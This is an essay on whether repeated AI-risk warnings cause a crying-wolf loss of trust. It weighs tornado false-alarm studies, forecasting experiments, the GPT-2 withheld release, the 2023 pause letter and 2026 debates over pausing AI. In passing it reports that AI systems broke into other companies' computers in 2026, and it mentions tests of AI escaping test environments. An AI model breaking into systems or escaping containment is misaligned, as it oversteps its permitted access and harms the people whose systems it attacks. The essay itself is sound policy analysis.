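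Others replied that frightened governments can move quickly. They pointed to controls that the US government had just placed on new models, and thought the government could settle the details after ordering the leading American companies to stop. But those controls affected the release of models, which is easier to stop than their development, and an order to American companies would not bind China. Still, the need for preparation is a better reason to ask early for the means to stop, as the AI companies' employees did, than to demand an immediate halt.

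Campaigners who demand an immediate halt say that doing so helps build support even when nobody halts. Organisers of protests outside AI companies note that, after one protest, Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause if other companies verifiably did so. They also say that a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind prompted a journalist's question, to which Demis Hassabis replied that he would support a pause if everyone paused. These are the organisers' own claims, and the companies may have had other reasons. If the organisers are even partly right, calling for a halt early can increase campaigners' influence as well as reduce it.

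Grace also argued in 2026 that pausing once would make it easier to pause again. Governments would already have the machinery for it, and people who now think that nobody can stop AI would have seen it done. She thinks much of the public dislikes AI but feels powerless, and that a successful pause would encourage them to demand more.

The Covid-19 pandemic is an awkward precedent for this. One reader pointed out that before 2020 most people presumably accepted that a pandemic could require drastic measures. After living through them, more people judged the measures harshly, and their opponents had had years to organise. Governments had more practice at imposing such measures, but perhaps less public support for doing so again. Others answered that lockdowns disrupted everyone's lives, whereas a halt to training new models would hardly affect most people. They added that the pandemic taught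 governments how to develop and distribute vaccines quickly.

Both sides could be right, because a pause could give officials practice without winning public support for another one. Officials would learn how to count chips and inspect data centres whether or not the public liked the pause. But people would be more willing to pause again only if they thought the first pause had worked and been worthwhile. It would be hard to convince them, because they wouldn't see the harm that a successful pause had prevented.

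Some movements have lost their audience after a false alarm, and others have kept it. Campaigners have warned of nuclear war since the 1960s, and people still take them seriously although it has not happened. Climate campaigners kept their audience through decades in which the worst predictions did not come true. But people remember these movements because they lasted, and climate campaigners could point to rising temperatures. Nobody has collected a fair sample of movements that warned of disaster, including the forgotten ones, and counted how many lost their audience after a false alarm.

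### What happens after a false tornado warning

Weather forecasters have worried about crying wolf for decades, and their warnings provide much better data. The US National Weather Service warns an area when a tornado seems imminent or somebody has spotted one. It counts the warning as a false alarm if no tornado touches down there while the warning is in force. The share of warnings that are false alarms, called the false-alarm ratio, is usually about 75%.

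Most of the older research on hurricanes, floods and tornadoes found no crying-wolf effect, according to *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015). *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, by the economists Simmons and Sutter (2009), found a large one. It compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 across areas of the United States with different false-alarm ratios, allowing for differences such as tornado strength and warning time. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings were false alarms. Trainor and colleagues put the increase Simmons and Sutter found at 29–40%.

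If false alarms caused this difference, the crying-wolf effect kills people. But Simmons and Sutter counted casualties and did not measure how many people ignored warnings. Places where tornadoes are hard to forecast may also be more dangerous for other reasons, and a statistical model can adjust only for differences that researchers have measured.

Trainor and colleagues therefore asked people what they had done. Between 2008 and 2010, their interviewers completed 804 telephone interviews with households within weeks of 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings. People were less likely to act in counties where a larger share of warnings were false alarms. The study's estimates imply that a false-alarm ratio 10 percentage points higher reduces the odds of taking any protective action by about 18%, and the odds of taking shelter instead of doing nothing by about 39%.

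However, respondents did not seem to know how common false alarms were. Most of the areas had a false-alarm ratio above 50%, but 65% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 to 10. Their ratings also did not predict what they did. This is puzzling, because the crying-wolf effect is supposed to work by making people believe warnings less. People may learn from false alarms without being able to report it, or the counties may have differed in some other way.

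One such difference is the strength of the tornado, which the statistical model left out. A violent tornado sends more people to shelter, and it can also lower the county's false-alarm ratio, because the researchers included the year of the event in that ratio. This could explain some of the apparent effect. Only 11% of the households they tried to reach took part, and Trainor and colleagues urged caution about the result.

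They also asked people what a false alarm was. About 41% described a reasonable warning of something that didn't happen. Another 35% described a warning that nobody should have given, and a few said that forecasters had lied to them. If an AI campaigner's prediction failed, people would presumably split the same way, with some thinking the warning was reasonable at the time and others thinking it was hype.

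A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), used four online surveys of 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States, where tornadoes kill the most people. The actual false-alarm ratio in a person's county did not predict whether that person reported taking protective action. People who believed false alarms were common were slightly more likely to act, perhaps because those who follow the weather closely both notice more false alarms and take more precautions.

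When a warning proved false, participants reported much more relief and gratitude than during the warning itself, and no more anger. Asked how false alarms would affect them, 58% said they would be more likely to listen to the next warning and follow directions, while 38% said they would be more likely to second-guess it.

Chance alone doesn't explain the difference from the earlier result, because the margins of error implied by Lim and colleagues' figures exclude an effect as large as the one in the telephone interviews. But their participants were recalling what they had done, and what people say they will do after a false alarm is weak evidence of what they would do. The false-alarm ratio in their counties also averaged about 87%. A few more false alarms may make little difference to people who already get so many, but more difference to people whose warnings are usually right.

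Other studies are just as divided. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) found that both kinds of error reduced trust in the National Weather Service, and that people with less trust were less willing to respond to future warnings. But Demuth, Lazrus and Morss cite a 2016 study in which false alarms had no effect on whether people intended to take shelter. Overall, the field evidence suggests that false alarms sometimes make people less responsive, but that the public can hear three false alarms for every real tornado and still listen to warnings.

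### False alarms in the laboratory

Experiments can separate the effect of false alarms from differences between places. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had students play managers who decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000 of game money, and leaving the roads untreated cost $5,000 if they froze. The players saw a temperature forecast and a computer's advice.

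With these costs, it pays to salt whenever the chance of frost is at least 20%. The roads froze on 18 of the 60 nights. LeClerc and Joslyn gave some groups a computer that advised salting at a lower or higher chance than 20%. The table's last column shows how much more often these players made the choice the computer advised than players without advice did.

| Chance of frost at which the computer advised salting | False alarms, as a share of advice to salt | Freezing nights missed | Trust, from 1 to 6 | Extra agreement with the advice |
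|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 0 | 2.3 | 5% |
| 20% | 64% | 2 | 2.6 | 16% |
| 30% | 60% | 6 | 2.7 | 17% |
| 40% | 53% | 11 | 2.8 | 0% |

Players trusted the computer somewhat more when it gave fewer false alarms, which is a crying-wolf effect. But the setting with the fewest false alarms missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights, and players followed its advice no more often than would be expected by chance. Reducing false alarms slightly, by advising salt at a 30% chance of freezing instead of 20%, made no significant difference to trust, how often players followed the advice, or the quality of their decisions.

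Telling players the probability of frost helped more. Among those who received the best advice, agreement rose from 11% above the level without advice to 20% above it. Their expected cost fell from about $1,050 a night to $991, compared with $920 for perfect play. This supports the worked example's lesson that people forgive a failed warning more easily if they knew it might fail.

Stating a low probability can protect a warner's reputation but still fail to persuade people to act. In an earlier version of the game, players who saw a probability between 17% and 23% salted less often than players who saw only a temperature, even though salting was worth the money. A campaigner who believes that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10% faces the same problem, since many people will take that to mean it probably won't happen.

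Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, tested the same question with small amounts of real money. In each of 100 rounds, students chose whether to pay to avoid a possible loss. In one version, protection was expensive, so it was worth buying only when the danger was unusually high. In those rounds, students paid 88% of the time if they saw the probability of the loss, but only 62% of the time if they saw just a recommendation to pay.

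Every type of forecast lost influence over students as its errors accumulated, and recommendations without a probability lost it more than 50% faster. Explaining how the experimenters had worked out the recommendation did not have the same benefit as giving students the probability. Errors reduced compliance only when the recommended action was unusual. Students who stopped trusting a forecast went back to what they would have done without one.

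AI development continues by default. If people stop believing both the campaigners who say AI is dangerous and the companies that say it is safe, the companies will keep building, so the loss of trust hurts the campaigners more.

### The cost of having few false alarms

Forecasters can avoid false alarms by waiting for stronger evidence, but they will then miss more tornadoes. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reported that this happened between 2011 and 2015, when the National Weather Service raised its threshold for warnings. The false-alarm ratio fell from 73% to 70%, while the share of tornadoes that forecasters warned about fell from 75% to 58%. Simmons still saw merit in the change, because he and Sutter had linked false alarms to deaths.

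Accepting more missed events to reduce false alarms looks like a poor trade if false alarms do as little harm as Lim and colleagues found. The trade would be worse for AI if a missed catastrophe were irreversible. Forecasters who miss one tornado can lower their threshold before the next, but campaigners who wait until they are sure that an AI system is dangerous may not get another chance. Ripberger and colleagues found that missed events also reduce trust, which is another reason not to wait for certainty. Experts who privately expected a disaster but kept quiet would have little credibility afterwards.

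False alarms have a cost even when nobody loses trust. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent 234 million hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, time worth $2.7 billion. That is less than an hour a year for each American. A needless halt to AI development would cost far more, so a government has reason to ask for better evidence before ordering one than a family needs before going down to the basement.

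### From tornadoes to AI

A tornado warning is usually over within an hour, and everyone can see whether a tornado came. The counties in Lim and colleagues' surveys had received an average of about 12 warnings in five years, so residents could learn from experience how reliable the warnings were. Calls to halt AI development are rare, and nobody can say when most of them should count as false alarms. A 2023 warning that AI might escape human control could still prove right in 2035.

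This difference could weaken the crying-wolf effect, because a warning without a deadline never clearly fails. But it could also make the effect stronger. About a quarter of tornado warnings come true, and each real tornado reminds people why they should listen, whereas nothing comparable can restore trust in warnings of human extinction. Smaller AI disasters could restore some of it, but they would show only that AI can cause harm, not that it could kill everyone.

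Another difference is that AI companies and their political allies benefit if the public thinks safety campaigners have been wrong before, whereas no industry makes money when people ignore a tornado warning. They can bring up old predictions, and can attribute to the campaigners some they never made. Tornado warnings also come from one official source, while calls for a halt come from many people who disagree with one another, so a careful researcher may lose credibility because of a colleague's false alarm.

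A family with minutes to respond to a tornado warning has to rely on the forecaster's reputation, but a government considering a halt to AI has time to look at test results, incidents and the views of other experts. If that evidence is strong enough, the record of the people who first raised the alarm should matter less. Their record will matter most when the evidence is ambiguous, which is also when a halt might do the most good.

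The experimental results on wording probably apply to AI better than the casualty figures do. They concern how people judge anyone whose predictions fail, and they suggest that campaigners should give a probability and a time frame when they demand a halt. But a weather forecaster who says 25% can show that such warnings come true a quarter of the time. Nobody can check a 10% chance of extinction this way, because there is no series of similar cases, so the audience has to take the number on trust. Grace's scored track records offer a partial remedy. Campaigners could publish predictions that can be checked within a year or two, such as when AI systems will be able to do a particular job or escape a certain kind of test environment.

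## GPT-2 and other early AI warnings, and how they were received later

In 2026, people discussing whether to believe new AI warnings repeatedly brought up an old one about GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019 but declined to release in full. Many people remember that OpenAI called the model too dangerous to release, and that it turned out to be harmless. OpenAI published what it feared, how sure it was and what it found afterwards, so readers can check how much of that memory is true.

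### What OpenAI feared in 2019

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. OpenAI trained it to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. It could often continue an opening sentence coherently for a page. About half of its attempts on familiar subjects such as Brexit were reasonable, but it sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), lists several ways to misuse such a model, including writing misleading news articles, impersonating people, faking social media posts and producing spam. OpenAI therefore released only a smaller version, about 8% of the size, and withheld the full model, its training data and the training code.

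OpenAI called the decision an experiment, wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and acknowledged that other researchers could build the same thing. It hoped that a delay would give the field time to discuss when to publish risky research, and it promised to revisit the question in six months. OpenAI did not predict a catastrophe in the announcement. VentureBeat reported that Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage of OpenAI said they were not highly confident that people would use the model for more good than harm.

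### Nine months of staged release

In May 2019 OpenAI released a larger version of GPT-2 and adopted what it called staged release, publishing bigger models step by step while it watched how people used the smaller ones. It released a version half the size of the full model in August and the full model in November. Meanwhile, four research institutions studied the larger models.

Their results gave some support to OpenAI's fears. In a Cornell study, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, though a person had helped select GPT-2's articles. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but OpenAI thought a detector would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate to be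 useful.

Hardly anyone seemed to be misusing GPT-2. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) reported that OpenAI had monitored public forums, including some with a history of spreading disinformation. People there discussed misuse, but they appeared to know little about machine learning, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues believed that press coverage of the GPT-2 announcement had prompted the discussion, so the warning may have created much of the interest in misuse. They conceded that the threat from less skilled people was not as immediate as they had thought.

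OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" when it released the full GPT-2 model, but added that it could not be aware of every threat. Governments and organised criminals are much harder to monitor than online forums, and OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with the model.

Withholding the model had also become less useful, because by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated it. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish his copy but changed his mind after talking with other researchers. Students at Brown University published theirs, partly to show that it could be done. One of them, Vanya Cohen, argued that OpenAI was slowing research on countermeasures more than it was slowing copying, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019).

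GPT-2 was only partly a false alarm. OpenAI had said that people might misuse the model, and nine months without notable misuse don't refute that. But it overestimated how soon unskilled people would try, and it withheld a model that others could copy within months. The delay did little harm and gave outside researchers time to measure risks that had been speculative. Several other developers, including the Allen Institute for AI, also held back their larger models that year. The institute's chief executive, Oren Etzioni, applauded OpenAI's intentions but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

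### How the doubts dropped out of the story

OpenAI had sent information to selected journalists on condition that they published nothing before 14 February. The next day, the Independent published *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019), but the OpenAI statements quoted in the article do not contain that claim. In their headlines, Wired also called the model too dangerous to make public, and the Guardian told readers to brace for the robot apocalypse.

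OpenAI's representatives later said they had not meant to suggest that they knew GPT-2 was dangerous. They said they had not been sure it was safe and were more concerned about text generators in general. The Next Web reported this but still partly blamed OpenAI for mixing news about one model with a general discussion of ethics in the same email to journalists. The publication expected most of the public to keep believing the headlines.

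Researchers in the field were mostly irritated. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, summed up their two complaints, that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was keeping it secret to generate hype. He thought the first missed the point, since every layperson he had talked to was stunned by what the model could do. He was undecided about whether OpenAI should release it. He estimated that an organisation could reproduce GPT-2 for about $100,000, so withholding it would give everyone a couple of months to prepare. But withholding it would not stop a foreign government that wanted to influence an election, and would leave that government's targets with fewer tools to defend themselves.

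Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher, was harsher in a post that Zeus News reproduced. He agreed that fake text was a real risk, having trained a model to imitate product reviews in 2015. But he saw no benefit in withholding GPT-2, because he considered it a normal step that dozens of laboratories might have taken within a month or two. He also thought a publicity stunt was a bad way to start a serious discussion. The digital rights group EFF did not take a side on whether to release the model, but criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that developers have to consider how people might misuse what they release.

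These complaints date from the first days after the announcement, before anyone could know whether the misuse would come. OpenAI lost credibility with many researchers because of how it had presented the warning, not because the warning had failed, so the crying-wolf effect can't explain the loss.

The case also complicates the advice that campaigners should state their uncertainty, because the press may leave it out. OpenAI admitted that the danger might not come, which in theory should have limited any loss of trust. But the headlines omitted the admission, and seven years later people were judging OpenAI by a claim it had not made. Newspapers may likewise report a campaigner's warning of catastrophe without mentioning that the campaigner put the risk at 10%.

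### GPT-2 in the arguments of 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Mythos was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for a general release. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* recalls that OpenAI had declared GPT-2 "too dangerous to release" and that the industry had not taken this seriously. The article then explains why Mythos was different. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. In a test on the Firefox browser, Mythos produced 181 working attacks, while its predecessor had produced two. Programmers outside Anthropic had also noticed a change. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, said that AI-written security reports had been laughably bad until about a month before.

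Mint's *How dangerous is Mythos, Anthropic's new AI model?* also recalled GPT-2, and pointed out that far more powerful models had since appeared "without unleashing Armageddon". OpenAI's worry about GPT-2, however, had been spam and fake news. The article still concluded that Amodei, who had been OpenAI's research director in 2019, might be right this time, partly because Google, a direct competitor, had joined Anthropic's project to use Mythos for defence.

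Two months later, Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or pause frontier development. The blogger Manton Reece responded on 5 June, in *Anthropic self-improvement, pause*, that he was not sure he could take this seriously from "the folks who were worried back in 2019 about GPT-2". Anthropic did not exist in 2019, but Amodei, his sister Daniela and Jack Clark all helped write the GPT-2 announcement before they left OpenAI and co-founded the company. Reece still associated them with what he saw as a false alarm.

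Reece added that they might be right this time. Apart from GPT-2, he objected that a pause would be convenient for a company whose billions of dollars in revenue would keep coming in. He also thought society had fallen behind AI because it lacked imagination, not time.

When Amodei announced in November that Anthropic had delayed its next training run, the newsletter Tech Trenches listed GPT-2 as the first in a series of warnings. It followed this with Amodei's Senate testimony in July 2023, when he said that open models were heading down a very dangerous path, then Mythos, and then an essay on AI building itself that Clark co-wrote in June 2026, three days after Anthropic had confidentially filed for its stock-market listing. Tech Trenches observed that every warning in 2026 had appeared close to a product launch or a financing event, though it admitted that it couldn't prove anyone had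 timed them. The pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic released models and raised money so often that year that almost anything it published would have appeared close to one or the other.

Of these four pieces, only the Tech Trenches one is dismissive throughout, and even it accepts that Anthropic had probably delayed something. The other three mention GPT-2 but concede that the new warning may be right. The old false alarm seems to have raised these writers' standard of evidence. Mythos met it best, because outsiders could inspect many of the flaws it had found. Reece had only Anthropic's reasoning to go on, and nobody outside the company could verify the November delay. Four articles are far too few to measure an effect, but they suggest that people with a poor reputation can still have their warnings considered if they offer evidence that others can check.

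### The 2023 letter and the record of doomsayers

Critics soon compared the 2023 letter with failed predictions. *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* (Bailey, 2023), in the July issue of the libertarian magazine Reason, placed it after a list of predictions that had not come true. In 1963 the philosopher Bertrand Russell put the odds at three to one against humanity surviving the century, because of nuclear war. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. In 1970 the head of the Smithsonian Institution forecast that 75% of living animal species would be extinct before 2000. In 2002 a petroleum geologist expected oil production to peak around 2022, with war and possibly human extinction to follow.

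Bailey concluded that people should be skeptical of fears about AI. The signatories wanted developers to be confident that a powerful system's effects would be positive before they built it, and he thought that standard required nearly perfect foresight. He preferred OpenAI's approach of releasing weaker systems and learning from mistakes.

Bailey chose only failures, so his list cannot show how often warnings of disaster come true. It also mixes different kinds of prediction. Ehrlich presented his prediction as certain, and it was wrong. Russell gave odds that left a one in four chance of getting through the century. The 2023 signatories gave neither odds nor a date. If people are terrible at foresight, they are also bad at predicting that a technology will be safe. Bailey's stronger point is about trial and error, which works well as long as people survive the errors. He and Yudkowsky disagree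 about whether people would survive them.

Critics of Amodei made less use of the letter, since he never signed it. Tech Trenches goes straight from GPT-2 to his Senate testimony. Other sceptics treated the letter and similar calls for regulation as failed predictions. In December 2024 the journalist Kevin Roose, moderating a discussion at a New York Times conference, said that people were starting to discount the warnings "because systems keep being released and keep not ending the world". In the same discussion, the investor Sarah Guo said that people had once thought everything from trains to electricity was the end of the world.

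### Did people expect trains to end the world?

A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, who takes the risk of extinction from AI seriously, checked both claims soon afterwards. The writer found no sign that anyone had expected trains to destroy humanity. Victorian doctors did worry that the speed and shaking might drive passengers mad, newspapers spread alarm about railway madmen, and by-laws required "insane persons" to travel in a separate carriage. Fear of electricity was also about local dangers. New Yorkers reasonably wanted overhead wires buried after a series of fatal accidents.

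Some people did expect the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, to destroy the Earth. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop it because he thought it would create a black hole. But physicists agreed that it was safe and explained why. The writer found that the public had often feared nuclear power stations more than scientists thought justified, but found no credible claim that they could end the world. In every case, either laypeople feared the end of the world and experts reassured them, or people feared something much smaller, whereas many AI experts are themselves afraid.

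The Y2K bug is a more useful comparison. Old software stored years as two digits, and programmers feared that computers would fail when 1999 became 2000. They spent more than a decade fixing the problem, governments spent billions, and little went wrong. Many people now remember it as a panic over nothing, mistaking a successful precaution for a false alarm. However, programmers knew how to fix the Y2K bug, and nobody has a comparable fix for alignment.

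The search was informal and covered only a few technologies, but it is enough to refute Guo's remark as she made it. It does not refute a weaker version, because the doctors who warned of railway madness were experts and were wrong.

To test Roose's claim, the writer asked on Twitter for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had already proved wrong. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, many of them probably sympathetic, and none of the replies contained one. The closest examples were proposals for strict rules on fairly weak models. In 2023 The Future Society, a nonprofit, defined a class of models that could threaten humanity's existence if seriously misaligned, and set the lower limit for that class at 10²³ training operations. Meta had already released a model above that limit for anyone to download.

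The writer called this a mistake but not a failed prediction, since asking for a precaution is different from saying that disaster will follow without it. That is correct, but many people will miss the difference. If someone asks for a halt to training anything stronger than GPT-4, listeners will assume that the person expects the next model to be dangerous. People could later misread MIRI's draft treaty in the same way, because it would require approval for training runs ten times smaller than The Future Society's limit. The draft sets low limits as a precaution, but a critic in 2035 could easily leave that out.

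The writer advised campaigners to stress their uncertainty. One reader objected that hedged language rarely produces urgent political action. Another had found that many people will accept a 10% chance of extinction, so he tells them his own estimate of about 90%. He accepts that they may accuse him of crying wolf if humanity survives. The writer conceded that the accusation would be fair if no AI capable of disempowering humanity appeared within ten years.

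### Who was still listening in 2026?

The available polls suggest that many Americans supported slowing AI by 2026, which would be unlikely if early warnings had used up the public's patience. Rodriguez says that two-thirds of Americans, across the political spectrum, think AI is moving too fast. Krueger says that most Americans, including 70% of Democrats, would support American companies pausing on their own until Congress acts. Both want AI to slow down, and neither gives the question wording or sample size. The Future of Life Institute, also a campaigning group, found in 2025 that 64% of Americans oppose developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe.

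These figures cannot be read as a trend because they come from different survey questions. Someone may think AI is moving too fast and still oppose a halt, or want superintelligence banned but see no need to pause present research. Supporting a pause also doesn't imply trusting the people who first called for one. Most voters have probably never heard of GPT-2, in which case the warning about it can't have reduced their trust.

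According to Krueger, many people dismissed Sanders and Casar's bill in September as a way of sending a message. After the November elections, Representative Yassamin Ansari said that a pause on advanced AI development should be at the top of the Democratic agenda on the new Congress's first day. President Trump, by contrast, had called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax. Calling it a hoax implies that the people warning about it are lying, which some people come to believe about those who raise false alarms. But Trump had other reasons to refuse a pause, such as competition with China, and he might have said the same if OpenAI had released GPT-2 without comment.

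People inside the AI companies seem to have become more worried. In July 2026, the 1,386 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for the means to slow AI down. In November, Axios reported that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees no longer believed their employers could safely release their most powerful models to the public. Axios cited more than two dozen sources, according to Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models 'too dangerous to release'* (2026). These employees can see unreleased models, so an old warning's reputation should matter less to them than to anyone else. Their employers had changed their positions too. Altman did not sign the 2023 letter, but in September 2026 he and Amodei both called for slower development, though Amodei still rejected a pause.

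The clearest signs of lost trust come from people who follow AI closely but do not work at the leading companies. They remember GPT-2, have seen several warnings issued alongside new products, and cannot inspect the newest models. Some of them distrust a company but still take the danger seriously. Tech Trenches reported that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe laboratory. A person who doubts Amodei's motives may want a binding law because of that doubt.

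None of this can show whether the early warnings helped or harmed the later ones, because nobody can observe how 2026 would have gone without the early ones. AI systems became far more capable between 2019 and 2026, and in 2026 they broke into other companies' computers. Such events could have raised support for a pause even if people had lost a good deal of trust in those who gave the early warnings. Without the GPT-2 warning and the 2023 letter, support might have been even higher, or fewer people might have understood what the attack on Hugging Face meant because nobody had prepared them for it.

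A survey experiment could answer part of the question. Researchers could remind a random half of the respondents that OpenAI withheld GPT-2, then ask everyone whether they would support a pause. They could also test whether it matters if the reminder includes OpenAI's doubts or only the headline. The experiment would measure how a reminder affects opinion today, but not how seven years of retelling have already affected it.
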